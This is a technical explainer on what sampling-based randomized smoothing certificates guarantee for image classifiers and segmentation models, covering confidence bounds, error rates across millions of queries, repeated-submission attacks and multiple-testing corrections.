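# What probabilistic robustness certificates guarantee across millions of deployment queries

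## What a sampling-based robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate states that no change smaller than a given size to a particular input will alter a machine-learning model's answer. People want certificates because image classifiers are fragile. Given a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too slight for a person to notice that makes the network mislabel it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Many defences worked only until somebody tried a better attack. A certificate rules out every attack up to the stated size, including those nobody has invented yet.

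Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the input many times, counts the network's answers, and uses the counts to calculate how far the input could move before the majority answer changed. Because the counts come from a random sample, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. The standard version of the method comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Some other certification methods trace bounds through the network layer by layer. Their certificates have no error probability, but they restrict how the network can be built and trained.

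### One photograph, two classifiers

Suppose a photograph of a dog has every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The base classifier is the original model, which can be any network. It labels many noisy copies of the photograph, each made by adding new, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every colour value. It labels most copies "dog", some "wolf", and a few as other things. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier picks most often under this noise. It is idealised because nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, only estimate them by sampling. The top-class probability, p_A, is the true probability that the base classifier returns the leading class on a noisy copy.

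The method rests on one theorem. Suppose p_A is at least some number L, and L is greater than one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every picture closer to the original than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(L)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values. R is the certified radius. If L is 0.796 for the dog, then Φ⁻¹(L) is 0.83 and R is 0.41. An attacker with that much to spend could change a single colour value by about 105 of its 255 levels, or a thousand of them by 3 levels each.

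This follows from a worst-case argument. When the attacker shifts the photograph, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the region of pictures that the base classifier labels "dog" stays where it was. We know only that this region holds at least a fraction L of the original cloud, so the worst case is the region that holds the least of the shifted cloud. The density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack, and it grows in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, where this ratio is lowest, which means that the worst base classifier is linear. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, makes this argument precise.

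For a linear boundary, the calculation is one-dimensional. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(L) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and an attack of length d moves the centre d/σ standard deviations towards it. The remaining share of "dog" answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly when d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(L). In the dog example, at least 67% of the answers are still "dog" after an attack of length 0.2, and the share could fall to one half only if the length reached 0.41.

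L has to refer to all the noisy copies, including any the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a system that discards 90% of the noisy copies and gives one label to 90% of the rest. The reported vote share is 0.9, but the probability in the theorem is over all the copies, so it is 0.09.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from L alone, because a linear base classifier would be a counterexample. Real networks are not linear, and the formula can be very pessimistic for them. The same paper constructs a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. An issued certificate is false if its radius is larger than the distance within which the smoothed classifier is constant. An L that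 overshoots p_A therefore makes a false certificate possible but not certain, since the smoothed classifier may still be constant out to the claimed radius.

### CERTIFY: a class and a radius

Since p_A is unknown, Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure uses two rounds of sampling to find an L that is probably below it. It first runs 100 noisy copies of the photograph through the base classifier and takes the most frequent label, "dog", as its guess at the leading class. Then it discards those copies, draws 100,000 new ones, and computes L from the number that the base classifier labels "dog". If L is greater than one half, CERTIFY returns "dog" with the radius σ Φ⁻¹(L). Otherwise it abstains, giving neither an answer nor a certificate.

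L is a Clopper-Pearson bound, a confidence bound on a probability, computed from the number of successes in a fixed number of trials. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "dog". L is then the value of p_A at which a count of 80,000 or more would have a probability of exactly alpha, the error probability chosen in advance. With alpha at 0.001, L is 0.796. For any true p_A, L can exceed it only when the count falls in an upper tail whose total probability is at most alpha, so L is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − alpha. At this sample size and alpha, CERTIFY needs roughly 50,490 votes for L to exceed one half.

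CERTIFY computes the bound from a fresh batch because the class that won the first vote was probably a bit lucky, and a bound computed from the same votes would be inflated by that luck. If the same batch were used for both steps and two classes were almost tied, either could win by chance, and the probability of a false certificate could approach twice alpha. With separate batches, a bad guess does little harm. If "wolf" had won the vote among the 100 copies, its bound from the 100,000 would have been far below one half, and CERTIFY would have abstained. But *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting radii with a surrogate that needs less computation, describes a standard-smoothing baseline that uses the same samples to pick the top class and to bound its probability.

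### Which of the 2019 settings survive

The values 100, 100,000 and 0.001 were the defaults in the 2019 experiments and became a convention. Researchers have largely abandoned the 100,000 because it takes too much computing time. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified a safety filter built on a vision-language model. The image-only certificate still took about 156 seconds per input, with only 10,000 samples and a much newer processor. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give 10,000 to 100,000 as the typical range, but much current work uses numbers at or below the bottom of that range. Sun, Kim and colleagues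 (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, use 100 samples for selection and 5,000 for estimation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 50 and 1,950. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) computes its Clopper-Pearson bound from 200 samples.

Alpha has changed less. Sun and colleagues keep 0.001, as does the baseline in *RRISE*, while Delattre and colleagues allow 0.01. Relaxing alpha brings little benefit. When Cohen and colleagues varied it on ImageNet, the share of images they could certify barely changed.

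A smaller sample does not make a certificate less reliable, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at every sample size. It makes the radius smaller. For the dog photograph, with σ = 0.5, alpha = 0.001 and 80% of the noisy copies labelled "dog", the formulas give:

| Noisy copies in the estimation batch | L | Certified radius | Radius if every copy were labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.701 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
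| 2,000 | 0.771 | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.782 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

The last column gives the largest radius any image can receive at that sample size, however stable the classifier, because even n unanimous votes give a bound of only alpha to the power 1/n. Sun and colleagues certify image-matching systems with σ = 0.10, 5,000 samples and alpha = 0.001, for which the maximum radius is 0.2993. Seven of their eight systems have a mean certified radius equal to that maximum, so the result reflects the number of samples, and the systems may well be stable at considerably larger radii.

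### PREDICT: a class only

Often a service needs the smoothed classifier's answer but not a radius. The companion procedure, PREDICT, draws a single batch, counts the votes for the two leading classes, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that lopsided. If the p-value is at most alpha, PREDICT returns the leader; otherwise it abstains. Out of 100 copies, 80 votes for "dog" against 15 for "wolf" produce an answer, and 52 against 40 produce an abstention. One batch is enough here, even though the same votes are used to pick the leader and to test it, because the test is two-sided and a theorem by the statisticians Hung and Fithian covers this case. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's is at most alpha.

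With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per prediction on ImageNet, but they abstained on 12% of the test images. Abstentions fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and to 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can drive that rate up without falsifying any certificate. Suppose the dog's certificate of radius 0.41 is true, and an attacker shifts the photograph by 0.40. The smoothed classifier still returns "dog", but in the worst case with only 51% of the votes. PREDICT with 100 copies needs a split of at least 67 to 33 in a two-class vote, so in that case it will abstain more than 99 times in 100. The user then gets no answer, but the certificate still holds because it covers the idealised classifier, not a prediction made from 100 samples.

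### What the probability ranges over

For any input, with probability at least 1 − alpha over the randomness in the procedure, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then the smoothed classifier returns that class everywhere within that radius of the input. Only the noise is random. The photograph, the base classifier and p_A are fixed, though p_A is unknown. If alpha is 0.001 and CERTIFY is run repeatedly on the same photograph with fresh noise, at most one run in a thousand will, in the long run, produce a false certificate. That bound is the per-query failure probability, and it applies to a run before its noise is drawn.

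The guarantee holds for every photograph separately, including the least favourable one, and needs no assumption about which photographs people send. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states its theorem for a single fixed input. Because it also estimates a suitable noise level for each input, it adds the error probability of that estimate to alpha. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this kind of guarantee pointwise and contrast it with the marginal guarantee of their own method, which bounds the probability, over future inputs, that the method approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. Their method cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one, but it gives no guarantee for any particular input, class or group of users, and it requires the clean inputs behind future queries to resemble a calibration sample. A product description that gives only the figure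 0.001 therefore doesn't show whether the guarantee is pointwise or marginal.

A true certificate holds against every perturbation inside the radius at once, so the probability does not range over attacks either, and a thousand attempts are no more dangerous than one. However, the attacker must not know the noise in advance, because they could then pick an input on which that draw gives a misleading result. Zargarbashi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both assume that the defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has committed to an input.

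An alpha of 0.1% limits how often CERTIFY issues a false certificate across all its runs, including those where it abstains. It does not determine what fraction of issued certificates are true. Nor does it give a particular certificate a 99.9% chance of being true, because once the noise is drawn, the certificate is either true or false. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are almost exactly tied on a photograph and the base classifier is linear, so that a tiny perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's answer. CERTIFY will abstain in at least 999 of 1,000 runs, which satisfies its guarantee, but every certificate it issues for this photograph will be false.

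A certificate can be true even when the classifier's answer is wrong, because it concerns the stability of the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, whether or not the present class is right. In the 2019 experiments, with 10,000 copies per image, PREDICT returned the smoothed classifier's own class for nearly every ImageNet photograph, but that class was wrong for 30% of the test images.

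### Four questions about many certificates

For a single photograph, alpha bounds the probability that the procedure issues a false certificate. For a service that handles a stream of photographs, three more quantities matter: the total number of false certificates, the probability that at least one certificate is false (the family-wise error rate), and the share of issued certificates that are false. The expected value of that share, counted as zero if the service issues no certificates, is the false discovery rate.

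The answers can differ greatly for the same queries. Suppose a service receives 1,000 photographs, abstains on 400, and issues 600 certificates, of which 3 are false. That fails anyone who needed every certificate to be true. The false share of the certificates issued is 0.5%, five times the familiar 0.1%, even though the procedure worked correctly. Each of the 1,000 runs had at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so 3 false certificates is an unlucky but plausible result. The service would not know about them, because a false certificate looks exactly like a true one.

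Published descriptions do not clearly distinguish these quantities. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates with no error probability, says smoothing methods have "false positive rates below 0.1%" and considers even that too high where a guarantee must be absolute. The figure is correct for alpha = 0.001 as a bound on the chance of a false certificate per query, but the share of issued certificates that are false can be higher, because that share excludes queries on which the service abstained.

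## From 500 certified images to ten million queries

Cohen and colleagues evaluated their method on 500 photographs, taking every hundredth image of the ImageNet validation set and keeping alpha at 0.001. With σ = 0.25, CERTIFY returned the correct class and a radius above 0.5 for 49% of the images. They call this figure the approximate certified accuracy, because a few of those certificates may be false. The true certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which nobody can observe directly, is the share of images for which the smoothed classifier gives the correct class everywhere within that distance.

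If each run has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, the expected number among 500 images is at most one half. Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem that converts approximate certified accuracy into a lower bound on true certified accuracy. When they plotted the approximate figure and the bound against the radius, the two lines almost overlapped, so they left the correction out of their main results. The theorem also applies to ten million queries, where the correction is a smaller percentage but allows for about ten thousand false certificates.

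### How many certificates can be false

For a fixed radius r, an image is good if the smoothed classifier correctly labels every point within r of it, and bad otherwise. CERTIFY succeeds on an image when it returns the correct class and a radius above r. Success on a bad image requires a false certificate, which happens with probability at most α. The number of bad images is unknown, but it is at most m, the total number of images.

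What remains is how far bad luck can push the count above its average. Bernstein's inequality answers this for a sum of independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1. If V is the sum of their variances, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the sum exceeds its mean by no more than √(2V ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3. The square root is the ordinary spread of a bell curve, and the second term allows for the longer upper tail of rare events. Each bad image adds at most α to the mean and at most α(1 − α) to the variance. So with probability at least 1 − ρ, the number of false successes is at most

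B = αm + √(2mα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3

If Y is the number of successes, at least Y − B images must be good. The paper's Theorem 6 does slightly better. Good images cannot produce false successes, so α needs to multiply only the number of bad images, and solving the resulting inequality gives

true certified accuracy ≥ (Y − B) / (m(1 − α))

Here ρ is the probability, over the noise drawn for the whole batch, that the bound fails. Cohen and colleagues also set it to 0.001. For 500 images, the three terms of B are 0.50, 2.63 and 2.30, which add up to 5.43 images, or 1.1 percentage points. The approximate 49% becomes a guaranteed 48.0%. For ten million images, the terms are 10,000, 372 and 2, and the correction is 0.104 percentage points.

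The theorem covers only the images that went through CERTIFY. If the 500 had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a share of 49% would be about 4.4 points in each direction, four times the correction for false certificates, so leaving out the correction was reasonable for a research benchmark. A service has no such sampling error, because its ten million queries are the whole population it answers for, and someone received each false certificate among them.

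B also limits the total number of false certificates, whatever their radius, because CERTIFY issues one with probability at most α on any input. Theorem 6 allows a separate failure probability ρ at each radius on the accuracy curve. But a false success at any radius requires a false certificate, so whenever the total is at most B, the corrected count Y − B is valid at all radii together.

With alpha and ρ both at 0.001, the formulas give:

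| Queries | Expected false certificates, at most | Bernstein bound B | B as a share of queries | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 1.09% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 0.24% | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 0.112% | about 1,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,374 | 0.104% | about 10,310 |

The last column replaces Bernstein's inequality with the binomial distribution, computed directly. Bernstein's inequality gives only a slightly looser bound at each of these sizes. As the number of queries m grows, the share settles near alpha, because the allowance for bad luck grows only with the square root of m. The count keeps growing in proportion to m.

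Someone who cares only about averages can add alpha to the other errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues do this for their approval method, which needs less computation and is calibrated on 200 to 500 images certified in the usual way. They derive the method as if those certificates were correct, then in a footnote add the 0.1% failure rate to the 5% of false approvals that the method allows, for a total of 5.1%. This is right for their guarantee, which is an average over calibration sets. It would be too optimistic for one particular set of 500 images, where the Bernstein bound allows five false certificates, which would add a full percentage point instead of 0.1.

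### Why the real number is probably much smaller

The expected number is at most 10,000, and it would be that high only if all ten million inputs were about as unfavourable as an input can be.

A service can certify one fixed radius and answer only yes or no. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, calls this by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, the theorem requires p_A to be above 84.13%. If p_A is just below that threshold, a test with 100,000 noisy copies gives a wrong "yes" with a probability of about 0.001. That probability falls to about 4 in 100,000 when p_A is 84.03%, and to less than one in a trillion when it is 83.63%. Above the threshold, a "yes" is always true. Only inputs with p_A within a few tenths of a percentage point below the threshold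 add noticeably to the count of wrong answers, and ordinary photographs will rarely fall in that range.

A service that reports the largest radius it can has no such band, because L can overshoot p_A almost anywhere. But the overshoot is very small. For the dog photograph with σ = 0.5, suppose p_A is exactly 80%, which supports a radius of 0.4208. In the one run in a thousand where L overshoots, CERTIFY will typically return a radius of about 0.4214. That certificate is false if the base classifier is linear, since the formula is then exact. For any other network, it is true as long as the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same out to a radius 0.2% larger than the worst case.

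The Clopper-Pearson bound is itself conservative. A count out of n can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds. Voráček points out that the error probability can therefore equal alpha for at most n + 1 values of p_A, and is lower for all others. L also can't exceed α^(1/n), its value when all the votes agree, so an input with a larger p_A can never receive a false bound. With 100,000 copies, this applies to inputs with p_A above 99.993%, and with 100 copies, to those above 93.3%. Voráček proposes a randomised version of the bound whose error probability is exactly alpha for every p_A. It gives slightly larger radii, but a deployer who adopts it loses some of the unseen safety margin.

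So the real number of false certificates among ten million ordinary queries may well be in the hundreds or below. Any specific figure would be a guess, because the number depends on how many inputs lie near the threshold and on the shape of the network's decision boundaries, and neither is known. The estimate also doesn't cover people who want false certificates, since they won't send ordinary queries.

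### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The proof of Theorem 6 assumes that the images are fixed in advance and the runs are independent. In a live service, an attacker can use the answers to the first thousand queries to design the next one, which makes the outcomes dependent. The ceiling still holds as long as the service draws fresh noise for every query.

Let q be the probability that the next query yields a false certificate, given everything that has happened so far, including the attacker's choice of input. CERTIFY's guarantee holds for every input, so q is at most α whatever the attacker chooses. Suppose an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides each outcome, and the certificate is false when the number falls below q. Over m queries, the number of draws that fall below α follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability α. Every false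 certificate comes from one of these draws, so the number of false certificates never exceeds this count.

This is a standard argument. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states it as a lemma for arbitrary sequences of yes-or-no variables, and *New Techniques and Tighter Bounds for Local Computation Algorithms* (2014) proves a version by conditioning on the earlier outcomes. The last column of the table therefore holds against an adaptive attacker too. With ten million queries, the chance of more than about 10,310 false certificates is at most 0.1%. The attacker can still use up the safety margin by sending borderline inputs that push q towards α every time.

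The argument holds only if the noise is independent of the input and of everything before it. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that if the service draws fresh noise for every query, it doesn't have to keep a seed secret for ever. The argument still holds if an attacker learns the noise used for earlier answers. Reusing noise across queries would break it, because an attacker could then use earlier answers to choose inputs that exploit the noise.

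### Submitting one image a thousand times

Take again the photograph with the near-tie between "dog" and "wolf", for which every certificate is false. If somebody submits it 1,000 times and the service draws fresh noise each time, the probability of at least one certificate can be as high as

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

After 3,000 submissions, the chance of getting at least one false certificate can reach 95%, even though the service's guarantee holds for every run. The person keeps the one certificate and discards the abstentions, so anyone who sees only that certificate cannot know about the other runs.

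This matters most when certification gives an image some privilege, for example if a company lets certified images skip human review. At 100,000 copies per run, a thousand attempts would take over a day of processor time, which might attract attention. At 2,000 copies per run, they would take a fiftieth of that time.

A service can stop the simplest version of this attack by storing the first result and returning it for every identical submission. This does little against someone who changes one colour value by one level each time, since every version counts as a new input and has almost the same p_A. The service can also divide alpha among the attempts it allows. With an alpha of one in a million per attempt, a thousand attempts have at most a 0.1% chance of producing any false certificate. To do this, the service has to recognise related attempts or apply the stricter alpha to everyone.

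Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart, and that defences whose workings the attacker knows should avoid it where possible. Randomized smoothing can't easily avoid randomness, because its statistical guarantee comes from random sampling.

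Testing many points can also make a true certificate look false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) discusses a reported attack that compared the certified class with the winner of a sampled vote at a nearby point. Anyone who tests enough nearby points will eventually find one where the sampled vote picks the wrong class by chance. To refute a certificate, one has to establish the smoothed classifier's class at the nearby point with high confidence too.

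### A certificate followed by a prediction

That second point adds another source of error. Suppose a service certifies the dog photograph with radius 0.41. Later, a user sends a version that an attacker has shifted by 0.3, and the service runs PREDICT on it. The user wants to know the chance that PREDICT returns something other than "dog".

This can happen in two ways. The certificate may be false, with probability at most α, or PREDICT may return a class that differs from the smoothed classifier's, also with probability at most α. If neither happens, the smoothed classifier's class at the shifted photograph is "dog", and PREDICT either returns "dog" or abstains. The chance of a contradictory answer is therefore at most 2α, or 0.2% with the usual setting. This bound holds even if the two errors are not independent, and even if the attacker chooses the shift after seeing the certificate,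 as long as PREDICT then uses fresh noise.

The bound is slightly loose because the proof of PREDICT's guarantee omits a factor, the probability that a wrong class leads the vote. For ten million certificates, each followed by one prediction, the bound allows up to 20,000 contradictions in expectation. The Bernstein bound for 20 million steps is 20,528.

The bound on the probability of error gets weaker as more predictions rely on the same certificate. For k shifted versions of the same photograph, it is (k + 1)α, which exceeds 1 at a thousand versions and so guarantees nothing. A true certificate holds for all thousand versions at once, but each sampled prediction adds its own chance of error.

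### The price of a much smaller alpha

A deployer who wants all ten million certificates to be true can lower alpha using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability among the certificates. By the union bound, the probability that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. With alpha at 10⁻⁹, that sum is at most 0.01, so all ten million certificates are true with probability at least 99%, whatever the dependence between them.

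*LipNeXt* argues that lowering the failure rate of smoothing takes a significantly greater number of noisy images. How many more depends on the input, and in the best case it is surprisingly few. If all n copies receive the same label, the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For large n, L falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n. Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes the error probability a million times smaller but only triples ln(1/α), so three times as many samples give exactly the same radius.

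When the votes are split, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give an approximation to the radius that CERTIFY will return on average:

R ≈ σ Φ⁻¹(p_A − z √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n))

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. It rises from 3.09 to 6.00 between the two settings, and since n sits under a square root, the same radius now takes about 3.8 times as many samples. Without the extra samples the radius shrinks, by an amount that depends heavily on n. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound gives these radii, in multiples of σ:

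| Noisy copies | All agree, α = 10⁻³ | All agree, α = 10⁻⁹ | 80% agree, α = 10⁻³ | 80% agree, α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.53 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.04 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

At 100,000 copies, the stricter alpha reduces the radius by 7% for a unanimous input and by under 2% for the dog photograph. This fits the 2019 finding that certified accuracy hardly depends on alpha. At 100 copies, it reduces the radius by 41% for the unanimous input and to practically zero for the dog photograph. A certificate also requires L to exceed one half, so the number of copies, n, must be greater than log₂(1/α). The minimum is 10 copies for an alpha of 10⁻³ and 30 for 10⁻⁹.

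Inputs near the threshold need many noisy copies at any alpha. For the service that certifies a fixed radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, p_A must exceed 84.13%. An input whose copies all get the same label needs 40 copies at an alpha of 10⁻³ and 120 at 10⁻⁹. For an even chance of a certificate, an input with a p_A of 85% needs about 17,000 copies at the looser alpha and 64,000 at the stricter one, and an input at 84.5% needs about 95,000 and 360,000. The stricter alpha multiplies the number of copies by three or four, while going from a unanimous input to one at 84.5% multiplies it by more than 2,000.

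*LipNeXt*'s objection is therefore weaker than it sounds if the concern is the number of false certificates, but it holds for anyone who needs the probability of one to be zero. Standard CERTIFY also uses 100,000 copies for every input, including those for which 40 would be enough. Voráček observes that fixing alpha and n leaves the probability of refusing an input that deserved a certificate uncontrolled. When p_A is away from the threshold, that probability becomes needlessly small. For example, a thousand copies are enough to tell a p_A of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with about a 2 in a billion chance of a mistake.

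### What ten million certificates cost to compute

Certifying ten million ImageNet photographs at the 2019 speed of 110 seconds each would take one graphics processor 35 years. The time per image has not fallen since, because faster hardware has been used to run larger networks. In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image when running a vision transformer on 100,000 copies of each image with an A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, ten million images would take one processor 39 years, and a service that received ten million images every day would need about 14,300 A100s running continuously. Lowering alpha to 10⁻⁹ while keeping the radii the same would raise the 39 years to between 117 and 150.

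Most of the available reduction in computing time comes from drawing fewer samples. Seferis and colleagues report that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) gives a time of 5 to 10 seconds per certificate with 10,000 samples on an A100, or roughly 1.6 to 3.2 processor-years for ten million, although its models predict numbers instead of classes. Stopping as soon as the votes determine the result also saves time. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Voráček's method of early stopping took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 8 processor-years for ten million, and certified almost the same share of images as drawing the full 100,000 samples.

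Lin and colleagues' own method is even faster, at 10.8 seconds, but the counts above do not apply to it. It runs the network once, approximates how the output would vary under noise, and samples from that approximation. Alpha accounts for the sampling error but not the approximation error, which could be large. For ImageNet networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified the correct class for 0.4% of images even at radius zero. The new method certified 67%, also with a network trained without noise. If both figures describe the same network under the same noise, most of the lower bounds behind the 67% must exceed the true p_A, and changing alpha would not correct them.

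## One query, many certified statements

An image classifier gives one answer per query, so each query produces at most one certificate. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. A street photograph of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has 2,097,152 labels, and an attacker could try to change any of them. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies these labels from one shared set of noisy copies of the photograph. Running CERTIFY separately on each pixel with alpha at 0.001 could produce an average of up to 2,097 false statements per photograph.

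### SEGCERTIFY: a label or an abstention for each pixel

The two obvious ways to reuse CERTIFY both fail. The first treats the whole map of labels as a single class, which works only if more than half of the noisy copies produce exactly the same map. If each of 100 pixels independently kept its label in 99% of the copies, all 100 would keep their labels in only 37% of them. The second runs CERTIFY on each pixel and reports the smallest radius, so one unstable pixel, say on the border between a car and the road, makes the procedure abstain on the whole image.

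Fischer and colleagues propose a procedure, SEGCERTIFY, that gives up on unstable pixels and keeps the rest. The user chooses a threshold τ in advance, at least one half and below 1. This fixes one radius for all the certified pixels:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. SEGCERTIFY runs a few noisy copies through the network (10 in the street-scene experiments) and takes the most frequent label at each pixel as its guess. Then it draws a fresh batch, typically 100 copies, and counts the votes for each guess. The null hypothesis for a pixel is that the guessed label's true probability is at most τ. The p-value is the chance of a count at least this high if that probability were exactly τ. After a multiple-testing correction, SEGCERTIFY returns the guessed label for pixels whose p-values are small enough and abstains on the others. A wrong guess leads only to an abstention,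 because a label that is not the most likely one cannot have a probability above one half.

With probability at least 1 − α over the noise, all the labels that SEGCERTIFY returns for an image simultaneously match the smoothed classifier's labels, and those labels don't change under any perturbation shorter than R. The paper makes this claim for a model that abstains whenever the top probability is below τ, but that version is slightly too strong. Suppose a pixel's label has a probability of 0.76 and τ is 0.75. An attack of almost length R can reduce that probability to about 0.51. The label is still the most probable one, but the thresholded model now abstains.

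### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction compares each of the N p-values with α/N, which keeps the chance of any false label in the image (the family-wise error rate) at or below α. For the street photograph, α/N is 0.001 divided by 2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A hundred copies are enough to certify a pixel at the corrected level of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. When all 100 agree, the Clopper-Pearson bound is (4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/100) = 0.807, which is above the required 0.75. Two copies can disagree, since the p-value is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 98 votes and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ at 97. Without the correction, 89 votes would be enough. The correction mostly makes it harder to certify pixels that are stable but not extremely stable. If a label has a true probability of 95%, SEGCERTIFY would return it 99.6% of the time without the correction and 12% with it.

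A higher threshold needs more copies. Even with unanimous votes, this image needs at least 75 copies at τ = 0.75, 419 at 0.95 and 2,136 at 0.99. Fischer and colleagues ran into this limit with 300 copies. Their accuracy fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. The bound from 300 unanimous votes is 0.931, so no pixel can pass a higher threshold, however stable it is.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on up to α/1. It stops at the first p-value that is too large, and all the earlier ones pass. In the street photograph, pixels with 97 votes can pass only after 77% of the pixels have passed, and pixels with 96 votes only after 97% have. When there are too few copies for even a unanimous vote to pass under Bonferroni's method, nothing passes under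 Holm's either, because the first comparison is the same.

Both methods remain valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because all the pixels share the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to change label together. For Bonferroni, the union bound is enough. Holm's method needs one more step. Suppose K of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method first rejects one of them, it has previously rejected only false ones, so at least K hypotheses remain and the level is at most α/K. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the K true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/K or less. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most K × α/K = α.

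Dependence does matter for the number of false labels. The binomial ceiling on false certificates in a stream of queries relied on fresh noise for each query, but pixels in one image share their noise. Without a correction, the average is still at most 2,097 false labels per image, but a particular image can have far more. In the extreme case, one image in a thousand could have two million false labels and the others none.

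### How much of the image survives

Fischer and colleagues tested SEGCERTIFY on 100 images each from Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, and Pascal Context, which is more varied and has 59 classes. The network can label a shrunken image, and the labels are then scaled back up to full size. The certified results below use Holm's method and an alpha of 0.001 per image. The first accuracy column is for an ordinary network, and the second is for the same network trained with noise but not smoothed.

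| Images and scale | σ, τ, copies | Radius | Ordinary network | Trained with noise | Certified and correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, half | 0.25, 0.75, 100 | 0.17 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 6% |
| Cityscapes, full | 0.25, 0.75, 100 | 0.17 | 97% | 91% | 88% | 11% |
| Cityscapes, quarter | 0.25, 0.95, 500 | 0.41 | 93% | 87% | 83% | 11% |
| Cityscapes, quarter | 0.50, 0.95, 500 | 0.82 | 93% | 87% | 77% | 20% |
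| Pascal Context, half | 0.25, 0.75, 100 | 0.17 | 74% | 47% | 48% | 9% |
| Pascal Context, full | 0.25, 0.75, 100 | 0.17 | 77% | 53% | 55% | 22% |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from training the network to tolerate noise, and little of it from certifying two million labels together. On Pascal Context, SEGCERTIFY's certified labels are correct slightly more often than the unsmoothed network's labels, but many are still wrong. SEGCERTIFY abstains on 9% of pixels and labels 48% correctly, so about 43% have labels that are certified as stable but incorrect.

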